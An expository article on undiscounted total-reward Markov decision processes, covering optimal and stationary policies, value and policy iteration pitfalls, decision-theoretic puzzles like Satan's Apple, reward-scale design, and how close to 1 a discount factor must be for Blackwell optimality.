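The test also works for a gambler who wants to play for as long as possible. Let each bet pay a reward of 1, so the total reward is the number of bets made before going broke. With a 0.4 chance of winning, timid play loses an average of 0.2 units per bet, so a fortune of i lasts 5i bets on average. Staking k units first and then playing timidly gives an expected 1 + 5i − k bets. Since k is at least 1, this is at most 5i, so timid play is optimal.

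This total is an expectation and gives little information about the chance of a long game. In Ross's example, a player has 2 units and wins each bet with probability 0.1. The chance of making at least five bets is 0.0442 if the player always bets one unit at a time, but 0.1 if the player stakes both units on the first bet and then bets one at a time.

### When good stationary policies exist

If there are finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy is optimal. Hordijk derives this from his results on conserving policies when totals are finite. It also follows from the existence of a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is one that is best at every γ near 1. Discounted totals of non-negative rewards rise to the undiscounted total as γ approaches 1, so such a policy is also best without discounting. In the wait-or-take problem, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to take the reward at once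 rather than wait forever.

Finitely many states are not enough if there are infinitely many actions. Hordijk gives an example with three states. In state 1 the reward is 0, and the planner chooses any probabilities a and b with b ≤ √a and a + b ≤ 1. The process moves to state 2 with probability a, moves to state 3 with probability b, and otherwise stays in state 1. State 2 gives a reward of 1, state 3 gives a reward of 2, and the process ends after either.

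Repeating the same choice earns (a + 2b)/(a + b), which is 1.909 for a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, and 1.990 for a = 0.0001 and b = 0.01. The value is 2, but no policy earns exactly 2, because setting a = 0 forces b to be 0 and the process then never leaves state 1. As with the growing prize, the only conserving action is to stay for ever. Hordijk proves that an optimal stationary policy exists if the immediate reward is never 0 and certain conditions hold on the set of actions and on how rewards vary with them.

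With countably many states, an optimal policy may not exist. If one does, there is also a stationary optimal policy. Blackwell proved this for positive models, and Hordijk extended it to models with rewards of both signs whose total absolute reward is finite under every policy. Orkin's *On Stationary Policies* (1974) extended Blackwell's result to much larger state spaces, where for any probability distribution over starting states, some stationary policy is optimal from almost all of them.

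If there is no optimal policy, discounting can help find a nearly optimal one for a single starting state with a finite value and bounded rewards. A planner can choose γ so close to 1 that the best discounted total is almost as large as the undiscounted value, and then use a stationary policy that is nearly optimal at that γ. Removing the discount can only raise this policy's total, because no reward is negative. For the growing prize, the best stopping step is about 10 at γ = 0.99, which earns 0.9 undiscounted, and about 100 at γ = 0.9999, which earns 0.99. Blackwell's main theorem shows that if the value averaged over starting states is finite, then for every ε > 0 some stationary policy has an average total within ε of it.

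There may be no stationary policy that comes within ε of the optimal value from every starting state. In Blackwell's example, a planner at level n can leave and collect 2ⁿ − 1 as a series of rewards of 1, or try to climb to level n + 1, which succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the process with nothing. Climbing k levels and then leaving is worth 2ⁿ − 1/2ᵏ, so the value of level n is 2ⁿ. A stationary policy that never leaves earns 0, and one that leaves at some level n earns 2ⁿ − 1 there, which is 1 below the value. So for any ε below 1, every stationary policy is more than ε below the value at some starting level. A planner who counts steps, however, can come within 1/2ᵏ of the value from every level by leaving after k successful climbs.

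Donald Ornstein showed in 1969 that the difficulty disappears if the planner measures the shortfall as a percentage of the value. With countably many states and finite values, for every ε > 0 some stationary policy earns at least (1 − ε) times the value from every starting state. In Blackwell's example, a planner who climbs when below level 7 and leaves otherwise earns at least 127/128 of the value, or more than 99%, from any starting level.

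Hordijk's results on nearly conserving actions also show that the tolerated loss needs to be proportional to the value. Suppose that leaving at level n gives a reward of (1 − 1/n) · 2ⁿ, which is 2ⁿ/n less than the value 2ⁿ. This loss is at least 2 at every level, so a planner who rules out any action that loses more than 1 can only climb for ever and receives no reward. If the tolerance is instead a fixed fraction of the value, the planner may leave at high levels and can come as close to the value as desired. Hordijk proves that a proportional tolerance always leaves enough actions to approach the value.

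Ornstein's guarantee fails if there are uncountably many states. He constructed a model in which a planner can reach a goal with probability as close to 1 as desired from every state, but every stationary policy reaches it with probability below 1/2 from at least one state. Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, obtained a weaker result that holds even with uncountably many states. For any fraction below 1 and any distribution over starting states, some stationary policy earns at least that fraction of the value from almost all of them. Feinberg, in *Total Reward Criteria*, reports that Manfred Schäl and William Sudderth later found and corrected a gap in the proof, and that Blackwell and Ramachandran built a counterexample showing that "almost all" can't be strengthened to "all", even with a wider class of policies.

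When the best expected total is infinite, every stationary policy may still have a finite one. In another of Ross's models, the planner at level n can climb to level n + 1 or take a gamble that returns to level 1 with some probability and otherwise ends the process. Suppose climbing pays nothing, each gamble pays 1, and the chance of surviving a gamble at level n is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. A planner who first gambles at level 1, and then climbs one level higher before each new gamble, survives every gamble with probability about 0.29, so the expected total is infinite. A stationary policy, randomised or not, has the same chance of surviving each round, and that chance is below 1, so its expected total is finite.

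### Choosing when no option is best

The growing prize has a counterpart in philosophy. In 1983 John Pollock posed a puzzle, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), about when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves for ever. Drinking it on any given day is a mistake, because it would be better the next day, but never drinking it wastes it.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that if there is no best option, the question "What should I do?" has no single answer. They imagine that God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. If the benefit of a longer life has an upper limit, the person can follow the vague guideline of picking a very large number. If the benefit grows in proportion to length, no number is large enough, so even this guideline does not apply. The person can then only rank the choices, for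 example by judging that asking for two years is better than asking for one.

In the bounded case, near-optimal policies make the guideline precise. Stopping the growing prize at step 100 gives up 0.01, and stopping at step 10,000 gives up 0.0001, so it matters little which late step the planner picks. The double-or-quit game is an unbounded case, like the unbounded lifespans. Its value is infinite, but every plan to quit after a fixed number of bets has a finite expected reward, and one more bet always raises that reward by 20%.

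A ranking still doesn't explain why anyone would choose step 100 when step 101 is better. Arntzenius and colleagues treat this as a familiar puzzle about motivation, like that of Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and will eat one rather than starve. The comparison is imperfect because the bales are equally good, whereas step 101 is strictly better than step 100.

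In practice, a small penalty for waiting usually determines when to stop. If each extra step reduces the total reward by 0.0001, waiting from step n to step n + 1 is worthwhile only while 1/(n(n + 1)) exceeds 0.0001, so the best time to stop is step 100. But a planner whose problem has no such penalty can't simply add one, because the best stopping time depends on its size.

The puzzle becomes harder if the planner decides one step at a time. In a story that Arntzenius and colleagues call "Trumped", God offers Donald Trump two days in Heaven for each day he first spends in Hell. God makes the same offer every evening and Trump always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. They argue that he goes wrong by ignoring his own future choices. An offer that is good by itself can be bad for someone who will also accept all the later ones.

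The same diagnosis applies to the growing prize. The Bellman equation values continuing at 1, which assumes that the planner will later stop at a good moment. A planner who expects never to stop should value continuing at 0 and stop now. If the planner expects to stop at step 100, or at step 101 if step 100 passes, then continuing is better on reaching step 100. If the planner instead expects never to stop after step 100, then stopping at step 101 would be better than continuing, so that expectation is also wrong. No plan is consistent with the planner's incentives at every step. No policy passes Blackwell's test either, since such a policy would be optimal and no optimal policy exists.

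A planner can escape this by committing to a step in advance. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate this with Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take any finite number without penalty but is expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever else she takes, one more piece gives her more apple and makes no difference to whether she is expelled. If she decides piece by piece and her choices don't influence later ones, she should take every piece, and is expelled. If she can bind herself to stop after a million pieces, she keeps the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve's fault is that she can't bind herself, not that she is irrational. They deny that a sequence of rational choices can be irrational as a whole, because people only ever face individual decisions.

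The commitment also has to be extremely reliable. If Eve has an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each later piece against her plan, she will take infinitely many with probability 1, a point credited to Jamie Dreier. The growing prize requires less reliability, because a planner who misses the chosen step and stops soon afterwards gets a slightly larger prize.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects to this defence, which relies on the claim that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham argues that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should probably be rejected. If so, Eve's expulsion counts against the rule that required her to take each piece.

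*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* traces the trouble to a discontinuity at infinity. Each choice in an infinite sequence is better than the one before, but the limit of the sequence is much worse. In the growing prize, stopping later and later gives totals that approach 1, while never stopping gives 0. Agents in such cases are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave them worse off, even though their preferences have no obvious defect. Philosophers usually take this vulnerability as a sign of irrational preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but here the preferences over the individual stopping times are transitive.

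## Total reward when rewards are negative or of both signs

A planner facing the growing prize is tempted to wait for ever because the reward always lies ahead. When every reward is at most 0, waiting can at best avoid a loss. Strauch (1966) studied this case in *Negative dynamic programming*. A common example gives a reward of −1 at each step until the planner reaches a goal, so the total is minus the number of steps taken.

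The partial sums in a negative model never rise, so they either converge or fall to minus infinity. The value v of a state, defined as for positive models, is at most 0 and can be minus infinity.

### Why conserving actions are enough

The accounting used for positive models also works here. If the value of the starting state is finite, it equals the expected rewards over the first n steps, plus the expected losses from actions that aren't conserving, plus the expected v after n steps. A conserving policy has no losses. The last term is at most 0, because v is never positive. The policy's expected rewards over n steps are therefore at least v(start), for every n, and so is their limit, the policy's total. No policy can earn more than v(start), so every conserving policy is optimal. (If the value is minus infinity, all policies are equally bad.)

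The equalizing condition is unnecessary here, because a planner who postpones a cost forever never incurs it. Ross points out that the proof only needs the value to be non-positive, so some individual rewards can be positive.

If each state has finitely many actions, at least one action in each state attains the maximum. Picking such an action in every state gives an optimal stationary policy, even with infinitely many states. The growing prize example has no optimal policy, although it has only two actions at each step.

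### When value iteration misses a cost

Suppose a single state has two actions: "stay", which gives reward 0, and "leave", which gives reward −1 and ends the process. The Bellman equation is v = max(v, −1), and every number from −1 to 0 satisfies it. The true value is 0, the largest of these, because the planner can stay forever.

The value of a negative model is the largest non-positive solution of the Bellman equation. To see why, let w be any such solution and let ε > 0. At step n, choose an action that comes within ε/2ⁿ of the maximum in the equation for w. After n steps, the expected rewards so far plus the expected w of the state reached are at least w(start) − ε. Since w is never positive, the expected rewards alone are at least w(start) − ε, and so is the expected infinite total. Because ε was arbitrary, the value is at least w(start). The same argument, applied to the value itself,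 gives a policy that depends on the date and comes within ε of the value from every starting state.

Value iteration from zero again computes the best expected total over k steps. These totals never rise as k grows and never drop below the value, but their limit may be greater than the value. Yu (2014), in *On Convergence of Value Iteration*, gives an example adapted from Feinberg's survey. A player must choose a whole number n, wait n steps and then receive a reward of −1. Every choice gives a total of −1, so the value is −1. But for any k, the player can choose a wait longer than k and get a total of 0 over the first k steps. The best k-step total is therefore always 0, and value iteration stays at 0.

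Once the player has chosen a waiting time, the updates reach the right value: with m steps left to wait, the estimate is −1 as soon as the number of updates exceeds m. But the estimate for the opening choice is the maximum over infinitely many waiting times, and it stays at 0 because, after any finite number of updates, long enough waits still have an estimate of 0.

Taking the limit first and then updating again repairs this. In the limit, every waiting state has the value −1 and only the opening choice still has 0. One further update lowers the estimate for the opening choice to −1, because every wait it can lead to has that value.

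Maitra and Sudderth (1990), in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming*, prove that this repair works in general if one repeats it often enough. After each infinite run of updates, one takes the limit at each state and starts updating again. Ordinals, which continue the count past the whole numbers, label the stages of this transfinite iteration. The value at each state is the lowest estimate reached over all countable ordinals.

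More than one limit may be needed. Suppose the player first chooses n, then goes through n rounds of choosing a waiting time and waiting that long, and finally receives a reward of −1. The value at the last round's choice is correct after the first limit, the value at the previous round's choice after the second, and so on. The value at the opening choice of n is correct only after infinitely many limits. Maitra and Sudderth note that for any countable ordinal, some problem with countably many states and actions needs that many stages. They also describe an example by Blackwell with uncountably many states, in which no countable stage gives the correct value at every state.

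The theorem is mainly of theoretical interest, because no computer can carry out infinitely many updates. Ordinary value iteration converges to the value if every state has finitely many actions. In each state, some action then attains the maximum at infinitely many updates, so the limit satisfies the Bellman equation. The limit is at least the value, and no non-positive solution is larger than the value, so the two are equal.

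Value iteration can also start from estimates that are too pessimistic. *A Mixed Value and Policy Iteration Method for Stochastic Control* (2013) includes a proof that it converges from any guess between the value and some fixed multiple of the value. In the waiting game, let the guess be −5 for the opening choice and every waiting state, and 0 after the payment. The short waits are the first to reach the correct estimate of −1, so the player prefers them to the long waits, which are still at −5. The opening choice reaches −1 after three updates. Convergence can fail for guesses outside this range. In the stay-or-leave problem, the value is 0, so every multiple of it is also 0, and a guess of −1 never changes.

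### Choices that have no best option

A negative model with infinitely many actions may have no conserving action. Suppose the player chooses a positive whole number n and immediately receives a reward of −1/n. The value is 0, but every choice gives a negative reward, and n + 1 is always better than n. This does little harm, since choosing n = 1,000 gives a reward only 0.001 below the value.

The harm can be much greater if the player faces the choice repeatedly. Suppose that at each step the player chooses n and has a probability 1/n of having to pay 1, which ends the game. Otherwise the game returns to the same state. A player who chooses 2,000 at the first step, 4,000 at the second, 8,000 at the third and so on has less than one chance in 1,000 of ever paying. Starting with larger numbers brings this chance as close to 0 as we like, so the value is 0. A stationary policy has to use the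 same number, or the same random mixture of numbers, at every step. Its chance of paying is the same positive number each time, so it eventually pays with probability 1 and its total is −1, one unit below the value.

Ornstein proved that positive models have a stationary policy within any chosen percentage of the value. This guarantee can't carry over to models with negative rewards, because where the value is 0, any percentage of it is also 0, and the policy would have to be exactly optimal. Feinberg reports that models with countably many states always have nearly optimal policies that are stationary except at states where the value is 0 and no action is conserving.

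### Policy improvement

Policy iteration computes the current policy's total reward, then looks for an action that would be better if taken once before returning to that policy. In a negative model, switching to such actions never lowers the total. For every n, the new policy's rewards over n steps, plus the old policy's total from the state reached, are at least the old policy's total from the starting state. The old policy's total from the state reached is never positive, so the new policy's rewards over n steps are at least the old total for every n, and therefore so is its total reward.

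The procedure can stop too early, though. In the stay-or-leave problem, the policy "leave" has a total of −1. Staying for one step and then leaving also gives −1, so the procedure doesn't switch, even though staying for ever gives 0. The total of "leave" satisfies the Bellman equation, but the policy isn't optimal. Ross uses essentially this example to show that Blackwell's test fails when rewards are negative.

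Ross gives two conditions that make the test reliable. One is that the process always ends within a fixed number of steps. The other is that there are finitely many states and actions and every alternative action is strictly worse than the current one. For example, suppose someone needs N dollars as soon as possible and can either work for c hours to earn one dollar or spend an hour on a bet at even or unfavourable odds. With i dollars in hand, working all the way takes c(N − i) hours, while betting once and then working takes at least 1 + c(N − i) hours on average. Betting is strictly worse at every fortune, so always working is optimal.

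A planner can also break ties by discounting very slightly. With γ just below 1, staying once and then leaving is worth −γ, which is better than the −1 for leaving immediately, so policy iteration switches to staying. Yu notes that policy iteration based on sensitive optimality criteria of this kind solves total-cost problems with finitely many states and actions.

The reverse is true in positive models. If no switch looks better, Blackwell's test guarantees that the current policy is optimal, but a switch that looks better can make the policy much worse. Suppose the current policy for the growing prize is to stop at once. At every step, waiting one more step and then stopping earns slightly more than stopping immediately. Policy improvement therefore switches to waiting at every step, and the total falls to 0.

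| | Positive model | Negative model |
|---|---|---|
| The value among solutions of the Bellman equation | Smallest non-negative one | Largest non-positive one |
| Value iteration from zero | Always converges to the value | Converges with finite action sets, but can stop short with infinite ones |
| Policy that takes only conserving actions | May earn nothing | Optimal |
| Policy whose own total satisfies the Bellman equation | Optimal | May not be optimal |
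| Switching to actions that look better | Can lower the total | Never lowers the total |
| Finitely many states and actions | Optimal stationary policy exists | Optimal stationary policy exists |
| Infinitely many states, finite action sets | There may be no optimal policy | Optimal stationary policy exists |

### A bet that wins for certain and has an expected gain of zero

When rewards have both signs, the total may not be well defined. Suppose a gambler stakes 1 on a fair coin, doubles the stake after each loss and stops at the first win. The first win always leaves the gambler 1 ahead. For example, a win on the fourth bet pays 8 after losses of 1, 2 and 4. With probability 1 the gambler eventually wins, so the final total is 1.

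Every bet is fair, however, so the expected reward at each date is 0 and so is the expected total up to any date, yet the expected final total is 1. After 20 bets, the gambler is 1 ahead with a probability of more than 99.9999%, but has one chance in 1,048,576 of being 1,048,575 behind. If the gambler has only 1,023 to lose, the game has to end within ten bets, and the expected final total is 0.

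The Bellman equation allows both answers. Let h(s) be the expected future reward when the next stake is s. After a loss the stake is 2s, so h(s) = s/2 + (−s + h(2s))/2 = h(2s)/2. Both h(s) = s and h(s) = 0 satisfy this equation. With a first stake of 1, the game's value is 1 under the first solution and 0 under the second.

The discrepancy arises because the expected winnings and the expected losses are both infinite. The gambler places the k-th bet with probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ and stakes 2ᵏ⁻¹ on it, so each of the infinitely many possible bets adds 1/2 to the expected winnings and 1/2 to the expected losses. The expected total is therefore ∞ − ∞, which has no definite value.

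### The general convergence condition

Feinberg's survey of total-reward problems relies on the general convergence condition, which requires the expected sum of the positive rewards to be finite from every starting state and under every policy. The expected total is then a finite number minus one that may be infinite, so it is always well defined. It also equals the limit of the expected totals at finite dates, which rules out games like the doubling bet.

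Every negative model satisfies the condition, because it has no positive rewards. So does every positive model in which the value is finite. Discounted problems with bounded rewards also satisfy it once a constant chance of ending at each step replaces the discount factor. Hordijk's theorem on conserving and equalizing policies also covers rewards of both signs, but it has the narrower condition that the total of the absolute rewards is finite for every policy.

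The condition also excludes some problems that seem harmless. Yu mentions systems that can repeat a loop in which some steps have positive rewards and others have negative rewards. For example, if a courier can earn 1 on one road and pays 2 on the way back, repeating the trip forever gives a total of minus infinity, so a sensible courier would never do it. But the earnings alone add up to infinity, which violates the condition. A separate theory of shortest-path problems covers some cases of this kind.

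Feinberg reports existence results for models that satisfy the condition. If there are finitely many states and actions, an optimal stationary policy exists, as Blackwell and Nikolai Krylov proved. If there are countably many states and the action sets are finite, there may be no optimal policy, but Jan van der Wal proved that stationary policies can come as close to the value as any other policies can.

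### Value iteration with rewards of both signs

Value iteration from zero can fail here even with three states. In an example that Yu modifies from van der Wal, a player at home can stay there for free or borrow 1 and move to a state of debt. The player then has to pay back 1, and the process ends. Borrowing gains nothing overall, so the value is 0 at home and −1 in debt. But a player with only k steps can stay home until the last one and then borrow, for a total of 1. The value iteration estimate at home therefore rises to 1 after the first update and stays there. Transfinite updates don't help, because the estimates of 1 at home and −1 in debt satisfy the Bellman equation.

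The best total up to date k may also fail to converge as k grows. Suppose a player picks an odd date, receives 1 on that date, loses 2 on the next and receives 1 on the one after. Every choice gives a total of 0, but the best total up to date k is 1 if k is odd, because the player can pick date k, and 0 if k is even. This is Yu's second example, with the signs reversed because Yu works with costs.

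In these games, as in the waiting game, the player can always arrange for a cost to fall just after the planner's horizon. For any policy, v(start) is at least the expected rewards over n steps plus the expected v of the state reached. The best n-step total can therefore exceed v(start) by at most the largest expected cost that any policy can leave outstanding after n steps. If this bound shrinks to 0 as n grows, value iteration from zero converges to the value at that starting state. Yu credits the argument to van Hee and colleagues and applies it state by state. The condition fails at home, because a player starting there can be in debt at any chosen date. It holds at the debt state, where the estimate of −1 is correct.

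Yu offers two ways to correct the estimates. The first applies when the planner knows that no state has a positive value. A planner may know this without knowing the values, for example if no sequence of loans can produce a net profit. If the planner replaces any positive estimate by 0 after each update, the estimates converge to the value, provided every state has finitely many actions or there are finitely many states with finite values. In the borrowing game, the estimate at home stays at 0 and the first update gives the correct value everywhere.

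The second method doesn't require knowing the sign. It first solves the negative model obtained by setting all positive rewards to 0, and uses that model's value as the starting guess for the real problem. The value iteration estimates then rise steadily to the true value. A good policy's expected future costs shrink to 0 over time, so the guess's pessimism eventually stops mattering. Yu proves convergence from a wider range of pessimistic guesses, extending both van der Wal's earlier theorem and the result for costs alone. Yu concedes that finding a suitable guess can be as hard as the original problem when there are infinitely many actions, and leaves open how to find one efficiently.

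### Averaging a total that keeps oscillating

The stream (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) violates the general convergence condition because its positive rewards add up to infinity, but its partial sums still have a well-defined average. *The Bad Match* (Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1987) uses this average as a criterion for stochastic games. In these games, two players choose actions at the same time, and their choices and the current state determine the second player's payment to the first and the probabilities of the next state.

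Let S_t be the expected total payment over the first t stages. The averaged total reward is the lower limit, as T grows, of

(S_1 + S_2 + ... + S_T)/T.

If the payments alternate between 2 and −2, starting with 2, the running totals are 2, 0, 2, 0, ... and the averaged total, which is the amount the first player holds on average, is 1. If the payments start with −2, the averaged total is −1. The gain is 0 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the two streams.

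Judging a stream by its averaged total amounts to comparing it with a stream of zeros under average overtaking. The averaged total equals the ordinary total whenever that exists, and for a stationary policy with a gain of 0 it equals the bias. It is plus infinity when the gain is positive and minus infinity when the gain is negative, so it adds information only when the gain is 0. In a finite MDP whose best gain is 0 from every state, a bias-optimal stationary policy has the largest averaged total.

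As with overtaking, expected totals and individual runs can give different answers. Thuijsman and Vrieze report an example from Neyman in which a player wins or loses 1 at each step with equal probability. The expected total is 0 at every date, so the averaged total is 0. On almost every run, though, the running average of the player's total has a lower limit of minus infinity, so taking the expectation last would give minus infinity. When the expectation is taken first, the doubling bet also has an averaged total of 0.

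With two players, a gain of 0 doesn't guarantee a finite averaged total. Thuijsman and Vrieze describe a game in which the second player can hold the long-run average payment to 0 with a strategy that depends on the date, but can't prevent the first player from accumulating an infinite total. Thuijsman and Vrieze therefore concentrate on games where both players have stationary strategies that guarantee an average of 0.

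Even in such a game, a player may need to remember the past. In the bad match, the first player chooses in each round between going on and stopping, while the second player picks 1 or 2. If the first player goes on, he pays 2 now and gets it back at the next stage when the second player picks 1, and he receives 2 and then returns it when the second player picks 2. If the first player stops, he receives 1 when the second player picks 1 and pays 1 when the second player picks 2, and there are no more payments.

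The second player can make every expected payment 0 by tossing a fair coin in every round, so the first player can't guarantee more than 0. If the first player's chance of stopping depends only on the date, he can't guarantee more than −1. The second player can choose a date after which the first player is very unlikely to stop, pick 2 until that date, and pick 1 from then on. If the first player stops, he then probably loses 1. If he never stops, his total alternates between −2 and 0, which averages −1.

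The first player can do much better by keeping count of the second player's picks. Suppose he stops in each round with probability 1/(k + N + 1)², where k is the number of 2s so far minus the number of 1s and N is fixed. Thuijsman and Vrieze prove that this guarantees an averaged total of at least −1/(N + 1). With N = 9, he stops with probability 1/100 in the first round and with certainty once the second player has picked 1 nine more times than 2, and his expected loss is at most 0.1. A larger N brings the guarantee as close to 0 as he likes, so the game has a value of 0, but no strategy guarantees exactly 0.

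One can turn any game with this criterion into an average-reward game by making the running total the payment at each stage. Jean-François Mertens and Neyman had proved that average-reward games with finitely many states always have a value. Their method doesn't carry over directly, because the new game needs a separate state for every possible history and its payments have no upper or lower bound. Thuijsman and Vrieze left open whether the averaged total always has a value when both players have stationary strategies that guarantee an average reward of 0.

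## Specifying and training an agent with no time preference

The criteria so far rank given reward streams in models that the planner knows. In practice, a designer has to choose the agent's rewards, and the agent often has to learn how its environment responds. Setting γ = 1 solves neither problem, and it removes some of the protection that discounting gives against mistakes.

### Where zero lies on the reward scale

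Suppose that at each step an agent can either finish a task, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, or wait, which gives a reward of −0.01 and leaves the state unchanged. Finishing after n waits gives a total reward of 1 − 0.01n, and waiting forever gives minus infinity, so an agent that maximises total reward finishes at once.

Now the designer adds 0.02 to every reward, so waiting earns a reward of 0.01 and finishing earns 1.02. If the rewards stop when the task ends, finishing after n waits gives a total of 1.02 + 0.01n, while waiting forever gives an infinite total, so the same agent now never finishes.

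The shift does not change the overtaking ranking if the designer applies it to every date, including those after the task ends. Finishing at once then produces the stream (1.02, 0.02, 0.02, ...) and waiting produces (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, ...). Finishing leads by 1 + 0.01T after T dates, as before the shift. Total reward no longer ranks one plan above the other, because both totals are infinite.

But if the extra 0.02 stops when the task ends, the two plans receive different extra streams, because waiting collects the 0.02 for ever and finishing collects it once. After T dates waiting is ahead by 0.01T − 1.02, which is positive from date 103 on, so waiting also overtakes finishing. A per-step bonus that ends with the task therefore rewards the agent for prolonging the task, whichever undiscounted criterion the designer uses.

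Jonsson describes his invariance axiom as letting the zero point of the reward scale differ from date to date. Catching-up, average overtaking and the gain all satisfy the axiom. Total reward does not, because it compares a stream with receiving nothing, so its zero cannot be chosen arbitrarily. In a finite model, the zero has to be the reward of a process that has settled into its recurrent states, or some totals are infinite.

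Subtracting a constant creates the opposite incentive. Suppose a job takes ten steps and gives a reward of 5 at the end, while quitting takes one step and gives none. If the designer subtracts 1 from the reward of each step, the job is worth −5 and quitting is worth −1, so the agent quits.

Discounting can hide such a mistake. If the bonus stops when the task ends, waiting beats finishing only if γ exceeds 1 − 0.01/1.02, or about 0.9902. At γ = 0.99 the agent finishes the task, but at γ = 0.999 it waits forever. A designer who tests the agent at 0.99 and then raises γ to 0.999 to make it more patient would get an agent that never completes the task.

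### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

Fast and reliable methods exist for discounted problems, so a designer may approximate no discounting with a γ below 1. How close to 1 γ must be depends on the problem. In the three-state example, A's discounted lead over B is 2/(1 + γ) − c. For c between 1 and 2, B is better under average overtaking, but a discounting agent chooses B only if γ is above 2/c − 1. The threshold is 0.67 for c = 1.2, 0.98 for c = 1.01 and 0.998 for c = 1.001. For any γ below 1, the agent chooses wrongly for some c slightly above 1.

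In this example the mistake causes only a small loss. At γ = 0.99 the agent errs only when c lies between 1 and about 1.005, and it then gives up an average lead of at most 0.005. The loss is much larger in the farm problem where clearing the field costs 1,000. At γ = 0.999 the farmer never clears, and loses 1 unit every year relative to a farmer who has cleared the field.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as a value of γ below 1 above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. This is more useful than the classical definition of Blackwell optimality, which guarantees only that some policy remains optimal as γ approaches 1. A designer who solves the problem at a single high γ might find a different policy that is optimal at that γ but not at values closer to 1.

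Their upper bound on this factor relies on a fact about polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Two different roots of such a polynomial cannot be arbitrarily close together, and the smallest possible distance depends on the degree and the size of the coefficients. For c = 1.01, writing A's lead over B as a single fraction and multiplying by 100 gives the numerator

101γ² − 200γ + 99,

which is zero at γ = 1 and at γ = 99/101, or about 0.980. In the general proof, the Blackwell discount factor is a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1, so the minimum distance between roots keeps the factor away from 1.

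The argument needs rewards and probabilities that are fractions, and the bound depends on how large their numerators and denominators are. If the designer knows that c has at most two decimal places, the threshold is highest at c = 1.01, so γ = 0.99 gives the right choice for every such c. If c can be any real number, no single γ gives the right choice for every c. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) say in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* that any bound needs some restriction of this kind, and that a common denominator arises naturally when someone estimates the probabilities as frequencies in past data.

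The safe γ can be very close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite constructions with n states and random transitions in which 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold is about 2^(n/3). That is about a million for 60 states and about 10¹⁵ for 150 states, where ordinary computer arithmetic can barely distinguish γ from 1. With deterministic transitions, 1/(1 − γ) grows more slowly in the worst known examples, but still faster than any power of n. Value iteration is impractically slow at such a γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik still obtain algorithms that run in time polynomial in the size of the problem, because the time for linear programming depends on the number of digits in γ, not on 1/(1 − γ).

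A planner with no time preference can use a weaker criterion than Blackwell optimality, since only the gain and the bias matter. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) study a separate discount-factor threshold for each criterion in the sequence that starts with gain and bias in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*. For example, when the discount factor is above the bias threshold, every discount-optimal policy is bias-optimal. These thresholds are never higher than the one for Blackwell optimality.

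The gain threshold can be much lower. For deterministic problems with n states and whole-number rewards of size at most W, Uri Zwick and Michael Paterson showed in 1996 that 1/(1 − γ) need not exceed 8Wn³. With ten states and rewards up to 5, this is 40,000, so γ = 0.99998 is enough to find a policy with the highest gain. Gaubert and colleagues gave the first bounds for the criteria beyond the gain. For random transitions, earlier bounds of this kind assumed that each policy eventually settles into one group of states, regardless of the starting state. Allamigeon and colleagues removed that assumption.

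A designer who knows the model can avoid choosing γ by computing a bias-optimal policy directly. For full Blackwell optimality, Grand-Clément and Petrik describe a method that solves three linear programs at each of n + 1 levels, where n is the number of states, so ten states require 33 programs. In 2023 they knew of no public implementation.

### Learning which policy is best

An agent that has to learn the model faces a further difficulty, because the threshold can jump when the model changes slightly. In the three-state example with c = 1, a discounting agent makes the Blackwell-optimal choice, A, at every γ, so the threshold is 0. With c = 1.001, the threshold is 0.998. An agent that has estimated c from noisy observations cannot tell which case it is in.

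In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) isolate the problem in a model with one unknown number, θ, close to 0. In state 1, the agent can stay and receive 2, or move to state 2 and receive 0. In state 2, it can stay and receive 2 + θ, or move to state 1 and receive 3. Each observed reward includes random noise with standard deviation 1.

The best policy is to settle in state 1 if θ is negative and in state 2 if θ is positive. If θ is 0, both policies have a gain of 2, but the agent collects different rewards on the way to the state where it settles. Moving from state 2 to state 1 earns 3, which is 1 more than the gain, while moving from state 1 to state 2 earns 0, which is 2 less. Settling in state 1 therefore has the larger bias, so exactly one policy is best for each value of θ.

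Suppose that θ is 0 and the agent always recommends the best policy for its estimated model. However much data it collects, its estimate of θ is above 0 about half the time. It therefore keeps recommending the wrong policy about half the time, even though its estimate becomes arbitrarily accurate.

Boone and Tuynman solve this by treating small differences as ties. After t steps, their algorithm ignores differences below a tolerance of t^(−1/4) and uses the next criterion, here the bias, to choose among the remaining policies. After 10,000 steps the tolerance is 0.1. The agent explores by choosing actions at random, so by then it has tried staying in state 2 about 2,500 times, and its estimate of θ is typically off by 0.02. This is well below the tolerance, so the agent will almost certainly treat θ as 0 and recommend state 1. The estimation error shrinks roughly like t^(−1/2), faster than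 the tolerance, so the chance of a mistake goes to zero as t grows.

The tolerance delays the correct recommendation when θ is small but not zero. If θ = 0.05, the agent keeps recommending state 1 until the tolerance falls below 0.05, which takes roughly 160,000 steps. Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of a wrong recommendation goes to zero for the gain, the bias and every later criterion up to Blackwell optimality. They assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state, so no exploratory move traps it.

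The agent may never know when its recommendation has become correct. Suppose θ = 0 and the agent wants to stop and certify, with 95% confidence, that settling in state 1 is best. It would have to rule out every small positive θ, such as 0.000001, for which state 2 is best. No finite amount of data can do this, because a model with θ close enough to 0 produces almost identical observations. With enough data the agent could rule out 0.000001, but smaller values such as 0.000000001 would remain possible.

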